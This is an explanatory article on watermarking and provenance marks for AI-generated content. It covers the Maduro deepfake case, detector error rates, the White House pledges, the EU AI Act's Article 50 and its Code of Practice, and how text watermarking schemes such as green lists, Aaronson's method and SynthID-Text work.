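# Watermarking AI outputs: developers' commitments to safety and provenance, and the trade-off between transparency and robustness

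## What kinds of marks show that content came from an AI?

A provenance mark shows where a piece of content came from, and is either attached to the content or built into it. Developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures, sound or video on request) mark their output so that people and software can recognise it later. The worries behind this include fraud, faked news pictures and cheating in schools. Companies marked content voluntarily for some years. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has required it of companies that serve its market, according to *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a notice from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

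People often call the whole field "watermarking", which causes confusion. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reviews 49 American and European legal and policy documents and finds that the word sometimes means only hidden signals, sometimes also includes visible logos, and sometimes covers any method of tracing content. In the narrow sense, a watermark is a hidden statistical signal in the content's words, pixels or sound. The other marks in use are visible labels, signed metadata, and the logs or fingerprints that developers keep on their own servers.

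### The Maduro photograph

On 3 January 2026, US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. Within 20 minutes of President Trump's announcement, a man in Spain who goes by Ian Weber had used Nano Banana Pro, an image generator in Google's Gemini, to generate a grainy fake photograph of the arrest and had posted it on X. He told the news agency AFP that he wanted to see whether an account with fewer than 78 followers could make a picture go viral (*'Never expected this': Creator of viral AI Maduro image comes forward*, The Star, 2026).

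Gemini had put a visible mark on the image, but Weber cropped it off before posting. The pixels still held SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google builds into the output of its AI tools. AFP and other agencies used Google's software to detect the watermark and debunk the picture. Meanwhile, some people on X had asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which in some cases answered that the photograph was authentic.

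The picture kept spreading. Euronews (2026) found it on the accounts of a Portuguese party leader and a Polish member of the European Parliament, and PolitiFact reported that Facebook users shared one American activist's post of it 14,000 times. People also tilted, blurred or added a date to some copies. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran several copies through Google's reverse image search, the search labelled some "made with Google AI" but not others, though they clearly showed the same picture. Full Fact thought that cropping, filters, screenshots or photographs of a screen might explain the difference.

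One widely shared version looked like a photograph of a television screen. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, a check by a network of European public broadcasters, got a positive result from a clearer copy, though only in small areas of the image. Signed metadata would have been little help by this stage, because a screenshot is a new file that doesn't include the original's metadata. Weber added a comment under his post saying that he had made the image with AI, but almost nobody engaged with it.

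### What each mark is, and what destroys it

A **visible label** is a notice or logo that a person can see or hear. The developer's product, a platform or whoever posts the content may add it. Practice varies, and OpenAI, for example, puts a visible mark on an image when the user asks for one in the prompt. People can read labels without software, but cropping removes them, and a label that a platform shows beside the content does not carry over when someone copies the file. After the Maduro raid, the German broadcaster DW traced a viral video to its likely source on TikTok, where the creator had labelled it as AI-generated and it had drawn more than 13 million views.

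**Signed metadata** is a record of origin stored in the file. Software records which tool made the content, when, and what edits followed, then signs the record cryptographically. It uses a secret number to produce the signature, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public number. If somebody changes the record afterwards, the check fails. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it, and its records are called Content Credentials. In an early example from OpenAI, the record for a picture of a caterpillar listed the image generator, a later edit that added a Santa hat, and a change of file format.

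A Content Credential carries more detail than any other mark, but it is not in itself a sign of AI, since camera makers and news organisations use the same standard to certify real photographs. A checker has to read the entries. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, the company's own tool reports a match only when the record passes validation, names OpenAI as the issuer and includes an AI-generation step. Records can also be lost unintentionally. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots among the causes.

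A **watermark** is part of the content itself. For pictures, software changes the pixels too slightly for people to see. For text, a secret number called the key determines which word is used when several would serve equally well. Only a matching detector can read the watermark, which usually provides much less information than a Content Credential. The detector can show that the mark is there, and sometimes which model made the content and when. OpenAI puts both on its images because the Content Credential gives more detail and the watermark is more durable.

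How well a watermark lasts varies from case to case. In March 2026 several Taiwanese outlets revived another AI-made picture of Maduro, this time in a cell. Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, could still read the two-month-old picture's SynthID mark. A faked picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell also kept its watermark through screenshots and reposts, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. But some copies of Weber's picture went unflagged. In text, Anthropic expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

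**Logs and fingerprints** add nothing to the content. A log is a developer's store of what its system has produced. A fingerprint is a compact summary computed from a picture or recording, which can be used to search for near-copies. To check an item, someone compares it with the store. In principle, this could have caught the screenshots of Weber's picture, because the comparison works as long as the copy still looks like the original. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide for the Brookings Institution, notes that the developer has to indefinitely keep everything its users generate, which is a serious privacy problem. Both methods are optional under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, and IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, points out that they need a registry to search.

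| Mark | Who applies it | Who can read it | What typically destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Developer, platform or the person posting | Anyone who sees or hears the content | Cropping; copying the file without its caption |
| Signed metadata | The developer's software, then editing tools | Anyone with a C2PA reader | Screenshots, uploads, format changes |
| Watermark | The developer, during or just after generation | Whoever holds the key or has access to the detector | Heavy editing; in text, a full rewrite |
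| Log or fingerprint | The developer, on its own servers | The developer and anyone it allows to search | Deletion of the record; changes too large for a match |

### Detectors, classifiers and their errors

Watermark detectors work differently from most of the "AI detectors" that schools and newsrooms buy, which are classifiers trained to guess from style whether AI produced a text. These classifiers need neither a key nor the developer's help. Anthropic's examples of the stylistic signs they use include frequent use of the word "quietly" and sentences that deny one thing in order to assert another. A watermark detector ignores style and tests for one developer's pattern, so it can identify the source but cannot detect output from systems that don't carry that pattern.

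Classifiers have a poor record. OpenAI released one for text and withdrew it in 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy". Srinivasan notes that such tools have flagged short texts, writing in languages other than English and even the US Constitution as AI-generated. He expects them to get worse as better models write more like people. Classifiers also make mistakes with pictures and video. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reports that the classifier Hive gave a 96.9 percent probability that a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was AI-generated. Someone had apparently blurred the background slightly. Social media users then cited the figure as proof that Netanyahu was dead.

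One product can combine the two methods. When a user asks Gemini whether an image is AI-made, the app checks for SynthID and also applies the model's "own reasoning", according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Users would benefit from finding out which part of the answer is based on the watermark.

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of marked items that it finds, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it wrongly reports as marked. Neither means much alone, because a detector that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate. Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 pictures, of which 100 carry a watermark, with a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector finds 99 of the marked pictures but also flags 99 of the 9,900 unmarked ones, so half of its alarms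 are false. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise about ten false alarms, and only one in eleven alarms would be false.

This is why Srinivasan thought even 1% was too high for uses such as spam filtering or education. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google sets the rate for SynthID's image detector well below 1% for the same reason: a system that scans billions of files would otherwise make millions of mistakes.

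Such rates describe the statistical test, but the software around it can also fail. Lead Stories (2026), an American fact-checking site, found that Gemini mixed up the results of SynthID checks within the same chat. Google told the site in July 2026 that it had fixed the problem. In October, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said otherwise. Google updated the tool.

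Robustness is how well a mark survives ordinary handling and deliberate attempts to remove it. Forgery is putting a developer's mark on content that the developer's system did not make, for instance to discredit a real photograph. Anyone can paste a logo onto a picture, but forging a valid Content Credential in OpenAI's name should require OpenAI's secret signing key. Watermarks are harder to forge than logos but easier than Content Credentials. In 2024, Srinivasan thought removal was more likely than forgery and was unsure how much forgery would matter.

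### What a mark cannot show

A mark is evidence of where content came from, and of little else. OpenAI warns that a positive result does not confirm that content is accurate, unedited, legally owned or presented in the right context. For example, SynthID showed that Google's AI had made or altered Weber's picture, but that did not mean the event was invented, since Maduro really was in American custody.

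A mark does not show who wrote something. OpenAI's and Anthropic's marks do not identify the user or measure how much of the work the AI did. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the watermark even if a person wrote the entire original, because Claude chose the words of the translation. For images, SynthID alone does not distinguish a fully generated scene from a real photograph retouched with Google's tools.

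A detector can support the conclusion that content came from an AI, but it cannot establish that a human made it. It may find no mark because the content came from a model that never marked its output, came from another company's system with a different key, or predates the marks. The metadata may also have been lost on upload, or the passage may be too short or too constrained in its wording to hold a detectable watermark. OpenAI tells developers to treat a negative result as missing evidence, not as proof that a human made the content.

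### Disclosure and openness

"Transparency" has two meanings in this debate. Disclosure is transparency towards the public about content: letting people know that it is AI-made. Openness is transparency about the marking system: publishing how it works and letting outsiders run or audit the detector. (Legal texts use "disclosure" more loosely. Fábrega and colleagues point to a California law that counts a hidden, "latent" mark as a disclosure, although a hidden mark informs nobody until somebody runs a detector.)

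Disclosure needs marks that last and that people can read. Openness makes marks easier to read and lets outsiders test a company's claims about its error rates, but it may also make the marks easier to remove or forge. Someone with unlimited access to a detector can keep making slight changes to a marked picture until the detector no longer finds the mark, and anyone who knows the pattern can try to imitate it. These risks apply mainly to watermarks. The C2PA standard is already public, its signatures do not depend on a secret method, and people can remove the provenance record without knowing how it works.

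The value of secrecy in protecting a watermark is disputed. Srinivasan observes that marked output leaks information about the pattern anyway, so hiding the detector may achieve less than it seems to. Developers have so far compromised. In October 2026, Google opened a public site for checking content from its own tools and those of partners (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). OpenAI lets anyone check images and audio, but its service for developers has strict rate limits to prevent misuse. It began extending its marks to text in the EU that same month, but only organisations it has approved, such as research and academic institutions, can check text.

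## What have developers promised, and what does the law require?

### The White House pledges

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). These included promises about testing, security and provenance. ANSI (2023), the American standards institute, summarised the provenance promise as a commitment to "robust technical mechanisms" for letting users know when content is AI-generated, "such as a watermarking system".

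In the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, the companies promised to help users tell whether "audio or visual content" was AI-generated, through "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". This left out text, although ChatGPT, the best-known AI product of the time, mostly produced text. A White House official quoted in Dawn's *Tech titans promise watermarks to identify AI creations* confirmed that the pledge "applies to audio and visual content". A company could also meet this commitment with signed metadata alone, even though taking a screenshot is enough to remove it. The companies promised tools for checking whether their own systems had made an item, but they set no deadline for any of this.

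As of September 2025, more than two years later, Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies that had deployed hidden watermarks: Google, Meta and Amazon. Only Amazon offered a public detector. Google and Meta had published papers and code for their methods, but outsiders could not tell how closely these matched the systems in use.

Nobody could enforce the pledges, which the companies meant to last only until regulation on the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined watermarking more broadly, to include text, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Fábrega and colleagues collected ten federal bills on marking AI content from 2022 to the start of 2025, none of which became law. They doubt that companies will prioritize marking without outside pressure, since marks may discourage people from using the companies' products.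 So far, much of that pressure has come from the European Union.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and Article 50 contains its transparency rules. Article 50(2) applies to providers, meaning anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. Providers must put machine-readable marks on the synthetic audio, images, video and text their systems produce, and make it possible for others to detect that AI generated or altered the content. Article 50(4) applies to deployers, who use AI systems professionally. They must visibly disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The rule for text does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

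If these rules had applied in January 2026, Google would have had to mark the fake photograph of Maduro's arrest and make the mark detectable. Weber probably would not have had to label it, because he seems to have posted it out of private curiosity. X would have had no duty under Article 50, because it only passed on what a user had made. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) "strongly" encourage platforms to preserve marks, including metadata that uploading can remove, but the AI Act does not require them to.

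The Commission treats marking and detection as separate duties, so a provider that marks everything but offers no means of detection breaks the law. Article 50(5) adds that people must get the information, at the latest, when they are first exposed to the content. For machine-readable marks, the Commission takes "first exposure" to mean the moment when somebody opens the detector to verify the content. Under this reading, the provider doesn't have to put a notice on every AI-made picture. Anyone who checks is entitled to an answer, but people who don't check may learn nothing unless a deployer or platform adds a label.

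The law also sets a standard of quality. Marks and detectors must meet four requirements, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". The law makes allowance for the type of content, for cost and for the state of the art. The Commission explains the four requirements as follows:

- Effective means that people can actually use the system to distinguish AI-made content.
- Reliable means that the detector is accurate when nobody has altered the content.
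- Robust means that it remains accurate after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks.
- Interoperable means that detection works across different companies' systems.

What the law requires depends on what counts as feasible. The Commission applies the same test to every provider, so a small company cannot use a lack of staff as an excuse. No provider has to adopt a method that is still experimental or not yet on the market, but providers must keep up as methods improve. A text watermark that fails after heavy rewriting could therefore be lawful today and unlawful in a few years if somebody develops a better one.

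The Commission does not require marks on source code, including comments within it, or on single words, captions, messages that only machines will read, or an AI agent's intermediate reasoning. It also exempts "standard editing", such as correcting grammar or removing noise from a recording, but summaries and substantial paraphrases must carry a mark. The Commission counts AI translation as an exempt minor change, so Anthropic's watermark, which appears in translations by Claude, goes further than this reading of the law requires.

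A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The 7% maximum given in some Chinese reports applies to breaches of the Act's outright prohibitions, as the news site 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) points out. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

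### A late rulebook and a short extension

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, and companies had little time to study the details beforehand. The voluntary Code of Practice came out on 10 June, and the law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate on 8 and 9 July. The Commission approved its draft guidelines on 20 July. The European Commission (2026) explained in a covering note that it could not formally adopt them until they had been translated into all the EU's languages.

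Lawmakers granted one extension through the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It moved the deadline for complying with Article 50(2) to 2 December for generative systems already on the market before 2 August. The law firm Ropes & Gray stresses that the extension was narrow, because systems launched on or after 2 August had to comply from the start and the duty to label deepfakes kept its original date. Content made before 2 August needs no mark.

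The extension ended on 2 December as planned, Jarovsky (2026) confirmed that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. It is too early to tell how many companies met the deadline. Enforcement bodies are also new. Poland's AI office, the first national authority of its kind in the EU to be fully set up, started work only on 28 October, according to 凤凰网. It can inspect companies, order them to correct or stop using a system, and impose fines.

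National offices may matter less for the largest developers. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office supervises it. Anyone may complain to the authorities about a suspected breach, but the authorities do not yet have common technical standards for judging marks. 凤凰网 noted that EU-wide standards for marking and interoperable detection were still in preparation on the day the extension ended.

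### What the Code of Practice adds

Until those standards exist, the Code is the most detailed account of what compliance involves. More than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments helped draft it, according to the European Commission's Q&A, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Six independent experts led the work. The Code's section for providers contains four commitments, divided into mandatory and optional measures (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

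The Code requires signatories to mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata and a hidden watermark, on the grounds that no single method currently meets all four of the law's requirements. A company cannot rely on logs or fingerprints alone. The Code does not name a metadata standard, but IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that fits the description.

A PDF or Word document needs both metadata and a watermark. Text in a chat window or on a web page needs only a watermark because it cannot hold metadata, and even the watermark isn't required if the text is shorter than 200 tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and 200 of them make roughly 150 English words. Bontcheva and colleagues chose the 200-token threshold because current methods reach only a basic level of reliability at that length, and they expect it to fall as methods improve.

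| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark | Access to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required | Public, if the public may encounter the content |
| Text in a file such as a PDF | Required | Required, unless very short | Public, if the public may encounter the content |
| Plain text over 200 tokens | Not possible | Required | May be limited to verified experts |
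| Plain text under 200 tokens | Not possible | Not required | None needed |
| Source code | Outside Article 50(2) | Outside Article 50(2) | None needed |

Signatories must also try to preserve metadata that is already in a file when a user uploads it for editing. Their terms of use must forbid people from deliberately stripping metadata, and they must not sell or promote tools for removing marks. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence need only mention good practice in the documentation. Offering users a visible label is optional, because the duty to label deepfakes belongs to deployers. The Code provides deployers with a free EU icon built around the letters "AI".

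Signatories must provide a free detector covering every kind of mark they use. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society organisations must always have free access, with no limit on the number of requests.

This generous provision is hard to reconcile with another in the Code, which encourages limits on how often people can query a detector, to make attacks harder. A company can follow both only if it checks who its heaviest users are.

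Companies may restrict access to detectors for watermarks in plain text, because weak results could mislead the public. Verified experts must still have access, and the restriction must end once better methods become the norm. OpenAI's decision to let only approved organisations check text is consistent with this.

The detector must also report, where feasible, whether its answer is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. That would make answers from tools like Gemini that combine these methods easier to interpret. Companies must delete submitted content immediately after the check. If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still detect the old marks. A company that closes down must hand its detector to the authorities.

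Bontcheva and colleagues list the kinds of handling that marks should withstand. For images, these include cropping, compression, screenshots, and printing and scanning. For text, they include paraphrasing and translating a passage into another language and back ("translation cycles"). This is a demanding standard, and Anthropic does not expect its watermark to survive a complete rewrite. The commitment applies only "to the extent technically feasible", and it is difficult to see how a company could sign it for text without that qualification.

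Companies must assess how well their marks resist deliberate removal, copying and tampering, choosing attacks that are plausible for the type of content. They must also measure error rates on varied samples, including content their systems did not make. But the Code sets no maximum false positive rate or minimum detection rate. A company could therefore call its detector reliable whether it wrongly flags one item in a hundred or one in a million, though the higher rate would lead to many more false accusations.

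The Code sets a separate deadline for interoperability. Anyone with a C2PA reader can already check signed metadata from different companies, but someone with an unfamiliar picture may have to try several watermark detectors in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one remedy. They can use a common method for sending queries to the right detector, join a shared detector that covers several companies, or add a "signpost", a publicly readable mark in the content that shows which detector to use. A signpost would save honest users time, but it would also show attackers whose watermark to remove. The Code requires safeguards against misuse but does not specify them.

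Companies must test their marks before launch and regularly afterwards, document what they have done and show the documentation to the authorities on request. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they may use their own, and bringing in outside experts is optional. For now, each company therefore largely decides how its marks are tested. Regulators can demand access to the marks and detectors to check the results, but they would have to decide for themselves what results are good enough.

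### Who has signed

The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories, updated on 18 November, has 103 names for the providers' section. The list includes Meta, although accounts have differed on whether it signed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs have also signed. So five of the seven companies that made the White House pledges have now made a more specific promise, this time backed by a legal duty. The other two, Amazon and Inflection, are not on the list, and neither are xAI, which makes Grok, and the image generator Midjourney.

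The number of signatories is a poor guide to how much AI-made content the Code covers. Many small firms have signed the providers' section, as have the airline Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, but a single developer that hasn't signed could account for a great many pictures.

A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to obey Article 50. It must demonstrate that its own measures are adequate, and the European Commission warns that different national authorities will judge this case by case. The guidelines suggest that such a company should compare its measures with the Code point by point, and that it can expect more requests for information. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance, though authorities may count it in a company's favour when they set a fine.

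### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942, passed in 2024) covers images, video and audio but not text, so developers can comply without marking text, which is the hardest requirement to meet under the EU's Article 50. The act applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Their developers must build a hidden disclosure into the content, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free public detection tool. The legislature later moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply.

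China's labelling rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025, and they do cover text. Developers must add visible labels to content that might confuse or mislead the public, and hidden labels to file metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Unlike the AI Act, they also require platforms to look for the hidden label and, when they find one, tell users that the content is AI-generated. Under such a rule, a person scrolling past a picture like Weber's might have seen a warning without opening a detector, provided the metadata had survived.

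### Promises and practice

In 2025, before the law required companies to mark AI outputs, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used AI image generators. They worked out what the AI Act would require of different kinds of service, then looked for machine-readable marks and visible deepfake labels. Only 19 of the generators (38%) had adequate machine-readable marking, and only nine (18%) had adequate deepfake labels.

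These results date from more than a year before the duty began, so they do not show that anyone broke the law. They suggest that the voluntary approach had achieved little outside the biggest companies, even in the medium where marking was most advanced. The 38% figure counts services, giving a small website the same weight as a product with hundreds of millions of users, so the share of AI-made images carrying a mark may have been higher or lower. The audit would be worth repeating now that the extension has ended.

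Companies have been slow to mark content, and lawmakers have often been unclear about what they want from marks. Fábrega and colleagues compared policy with technical reality, using 43 bills and laws and six other official documents, nearly all American, from 2022 to early 2025. Two researchers labelled the themes in each document, with very high agreement. Of the 43 bills and laws, only seven were enacted, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 942. Most of the others lapsed at the end of a legislative session. Louisiana's legislature passed a bill, but the governor vetoed it, citing free speech and the need for further study.

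Some bills depend on distinctions that can't be made with a watermark. A North Carolina bill covers anything "created in whole or in part" with generative AI. That would include an essay with one AI-written sentence, which is too little text for a watermark detector to find reliably. Another bill, H 5450, addresses "deceptive synthetic media", defined partly by what a reasonable person would believe on seeing it, which a watermark can't show.

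The confusion over the word "watermarking" extends to its purpose. A guide to election risks from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, describes watermarking as a way to "mark your content as verifiably originating from you". This serves honest people who want others to recognise their work and so have every reason to keep the mark intact. A developer's watermark, however, has to work even when the person posting the content would rather remove it. The definition in President Biden's executive order describes the embedded information as "typically difficult to remove", a property that would have to be demonstrated for each watermark.

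## How does a watermark work, and does it harm the output?

### How a language model picks its next word

Text watermarks act at the moment when a language model picks its next word. The model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and software converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random, using the probabilities as weights, adds it to the text and starts again. (The examples below treat each token as a whole word.)

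Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* compares two prompts. After "The capital of Germany is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Berlin", so the draw produces that word almost every time. After a sentence about today's cold weather, "gray" and "overcast" are about equally likely, so the draw could produce either.

Computers usually make such draws with a formula that turns a starting number, called a seed, into numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so in Raschka's example one seed would always produce "overcast" and another "gray".

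Before each new word, the watermarking software combines the key with the last few words of the text and runs them through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input. This number, called the seed, influences which word comes next. Anyone who has the text and the key can later recompute the seeds and test whether the words fit them, without needing the model or the prompt. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model, because the software applies the watermark after the model has produced its probabilities for the next word.

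The main schemes differ in how the seed influences word choice. This determines how strong the signal is and whether the watermark changes what the model would otherwise have written.

### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes the scheme that is easiest to follow. For each word, the seed randomly splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. In the strict version, the model may use only green words. If the lists are equally long, a person who doesn't know the lists will use green words about half the time, so a passage of a few dozen words with no red ones almost certainly carries the watermark.

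The strict rule damages the text, however. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but half the time "Obama" would be on the red list and the model would have to write something else.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore prefer a softer version, which adds a constant, δ, to the raw score of every green word before the software calculates the probabilities. This mostly affects the output where the model had more than one likely word. Setting δ = 2 multiplies a green word's weight by about 7.4. If a green word and a red word each had a probability of 50%, the green word's probability rises to 88%, but a red word that had a probability of 99.9% stays above 99%.

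To test a text, the detector counts the green words. Let T be the number of words, γ the green list's share of the vocabulary and g the number of green words in the text. Unmarked text should contain about γT green words. The detector calculates how far the actual count lies above that figure, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose γ is 0.5 and a 200-word text contains 130 green words. Unmarked text would contain about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.24. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which unmarked text should exceed only about three times in 100,000, so the detector would report this text as marked.

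A watermark is much harder to detect in a short text. If 65 words out of 100 are green, the proportion is the same as in the example, but z is only 3, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would miss the watermark. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) puts the probability of a z of 3 in unmarked text at roughly one in a thousand.

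These error rates assume that each word is a separate random trial, which is not quite true of real writing. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name 30 times gets 30 green words, and the detector may flag it even though a person wrote it. To avoid this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues count each repeated sequence only once. Fernandez and colleagues at Meta found that this may not be enough, because people use some word sequences far more than others. They tried 50 keys for each configuration and kept the one whose false positive rate was closest to the theoretical rate.

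In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' own test, the small open model OPT-1.3B wrote about 500 passages of 200 tokens each. The passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector found 98.4% of them at the threshold of 4. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing memorised text.

The signal is strong, but the scheme creates it by changing the model's probabilities. At every step, the model is more likely to choose certain words than it otherwise would be.

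### Aaronson's scheme: the same odds from a different source

In November 2022, Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI, described a way to avoid this in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. His scheme leaves the probabilities unchanged and replaces only the random draw. Anthropic explains the principle with a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are as varied as before, but someone who knows pi can later work out where they came from. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal.

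He gave the exact rule in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). The software uses the key and the preceding words to assign each candidate word a number r between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. It then calculates r^(1/p) for each word, where p is the probability the model gives that word, and picks the word with the largest result.

Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and the key produces r = 0.5 for "grey" and r = 0.8 for "overcast":

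- "grey" gets 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.315
- "overcast" gets 0.8^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.572

The watermark selects "overcast", although the model gave it a lower probability. The exponent 1/p makes the choice depend on the model's probabilities, because a word with a smaller p needs an r closer to 1 to be selected.

Over many different contexts, "grey" still wins exactly 60% of the time. Under the rule, "grey" wins whenever the r for "overcast" is smaller than the r for "grey" raised to the power 2/3. The r for "overcast" is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability of this is r^(2/3), where r is the number for "grey". That number is also equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the overall probability that "grey" wins is the average of r^(2/3), which is 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer watermark from Meta, gives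 the proof for any number of words.

The detector recomputes r for each word in the text and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). These terms average 1 in unmarked text and more in marked text, because words with a high r are more likely to be chosen. In the example, "overcast" contributes ln 5 ≈ 1.61, whereas "grey" would have contributed 0.69.

Researchers call such schemes distortion-free, but the proof only shows this on average over all the values that r could take. A company with a single key gets the same r every time the same words come up, so in the basic version of Aaronson's scheme, the same prompt always produces the same answer. The model can also get stuck in a loop, because a repeated phrase leads to the same next word again. Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) classes Aaronson's scheme with green lists as one that systematically biases the output,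 and mentions prompts for which the bias is obvious.

The number of preceding words that go into the seed affects how often the watermark repeats the same bias. Short sequences recur frequently, so a seed based on one or two words causes a lot of repetition. Long sequences rarely recur, but changing one word spoils the seeds for many of the words after it. Aaronson's prototype used sequences of five tokens, including the new one. Meta's TextSeal reduces the repetition by switching at random between two keys, though this weakens detection somewhat.

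### SynthID-Text: a tournament between words

Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, also aims to leave the odds unchanged, but it produces more varied answers. Dathathri, See and colleagues described it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) and reported that Google was using it in its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic says that Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text.

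The software draws several candidate words from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and runs a knockout tournament between them. Each round has a different scoring function, which uses the key to give each word a score of 0 or 1. In Willett's simple explanation in *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking*, the software hashes the previous four tokens, the key and the candidate together, and the candidate scores 1 if the result is even.

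Four candidates make a tournament of two rounds. Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", the software draws "grey", "overcast", "overcast" and "windy", and the key gives these scores:

| Word | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 1 | 0 |
| windy | 1 | 1 |

In the first match, "overcast" beats "grey" by 1 to 0. In the second, "overcast" and "windy" both score 1, so the software picks one at random, say "windy". In the final, "windy" beats "overcast" by 1 to 0 and becomes the next word. Likely words still do well overall because they enter the tournament more often. Here, "overcast" took two of the four places.

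The detector recalculates the scores for every word in a text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text somewhat more. Each extra round adds evidence, though less than the one before. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Drawing the candidates one by one for 30 rounds would take more than a billion draws per word, but a faster calculation on the probabilities has the same effect. In their test on an open Google model, the watermark slowed generation by 0.57%.

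**With two words in each match, the tournament is distortion-free.** Before anyone knows the scores, two different words are equally likely to win, so each match is like choosing between the two draws by coin toss. Each word therefore keeps its original probability, however many rounds there are.

**With three or more words in each match, the signal is stronger but the odds change.** Suppose the software draws "grey" twice and "overcast" once. A fair pick would give "grey" a two-thirds chance. But both copies of "grey" always have the same score, so "overcast" wins whenever it scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, which happens a quarter of the time. "Grey" wins in the reverse case, which is equally likely. In the remaining half, the scores are equal and "grey" wins two times out of three. Its overall chance is 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12, or about 58% instead of 67%. Such a tournament favours less likely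 words, which can make the text worse.

Google uses the distortion-free setting in Gemini. To prevent loops, the software turns the watermark off when the same four-token context recurs within a response. This preserves the probability of a whole response as well as that of each word. Answers to the same prompt still become somewhat more alike, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge. A user who reads one answer isn't affected, but someone who asks for the same slogan ten times may get less variety.

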